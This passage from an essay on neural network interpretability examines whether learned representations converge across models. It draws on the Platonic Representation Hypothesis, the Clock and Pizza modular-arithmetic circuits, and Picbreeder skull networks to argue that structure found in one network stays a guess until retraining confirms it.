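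Measures of neighbours and measures of global similarity may differ in more than scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that they also compare different things. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a test that looks beyond neighbours by finding the shortest set of links that connects all the items. These links also matched more closely between larger models. The match was weaker when the links had to have similar lengths too, which again suggests that models share an arrangement more than exact distances.

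These findings are consistent with the results on circuits. A Clock and a Pizza that use the same frequencies place the numbers on the same circles, so their embeddings would score as similar on a neighbour measure, even though the networks add differently. Finding that two models represent the same things as similar therefore doesn't show whether they use that information in the same way.

### What has to hold across training runs

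The Carnot limit applies to every heat engine, however it was built. A network's internal structure, by contrast, can depend on its data, its starting weights and the path that training took. For example, networks trained on the same group operation from different random seeds learned different representations.

Kumar and colleagues think the skull networks differ because of the paths that produced them. In the Picbreeder skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent trained the other network directly on the finished picture, and that network learned the two sides separately. Kumar and colleagues compare the early discovery of symmetry to the emergence of two-sided bodies in flatworms, and write that in both cases symmetry became an organising principle for much that came later. They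 say Picbreeder's first discovery of symmetry happened by chance.

The skull experiment doesn't isolate the order of learning, though, because Picbreeder also differed from ordinary training in its human judges, random mutations and growing networks. An earlier study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley came closer to a fair test by using Picbreeder's evolutionary method with a finished picture as a fixed target. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, but a larger network is not necessarily more disorganised.

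For anyone reasoning from principles, an invariant found in one network is therefore only a guess about other networks until retraining confirms it. The claim that this task takes two attention heads would have looked like an invariant across the five models trained with different seeds, but it is false for GPT-2 small, and for some of the five at a different threshold.

The agreement about neighbours has held up in a much broader test, across architectures, training data and even kinds of input. Einstein thought a principle theory should start from an observed regularity like this one. But the agreement is only a tendency, which strengthens as models improve, and Gröger and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why neighbours converge when distances do not.

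Dependence on the data is the easiest to handle, because the data can be part of the premises. The derivation of the circle of months starts from word counts, so it already allows for a different shape if the counts change. Dependence on starting weights and training history is harder to handle. It causes little trouble for word embeddings, because training very probably reaches the best solution, and the word counts determine that solution's shape. But many different settings of the weights produce the same skull image, so the loss can't determine which one training will find.
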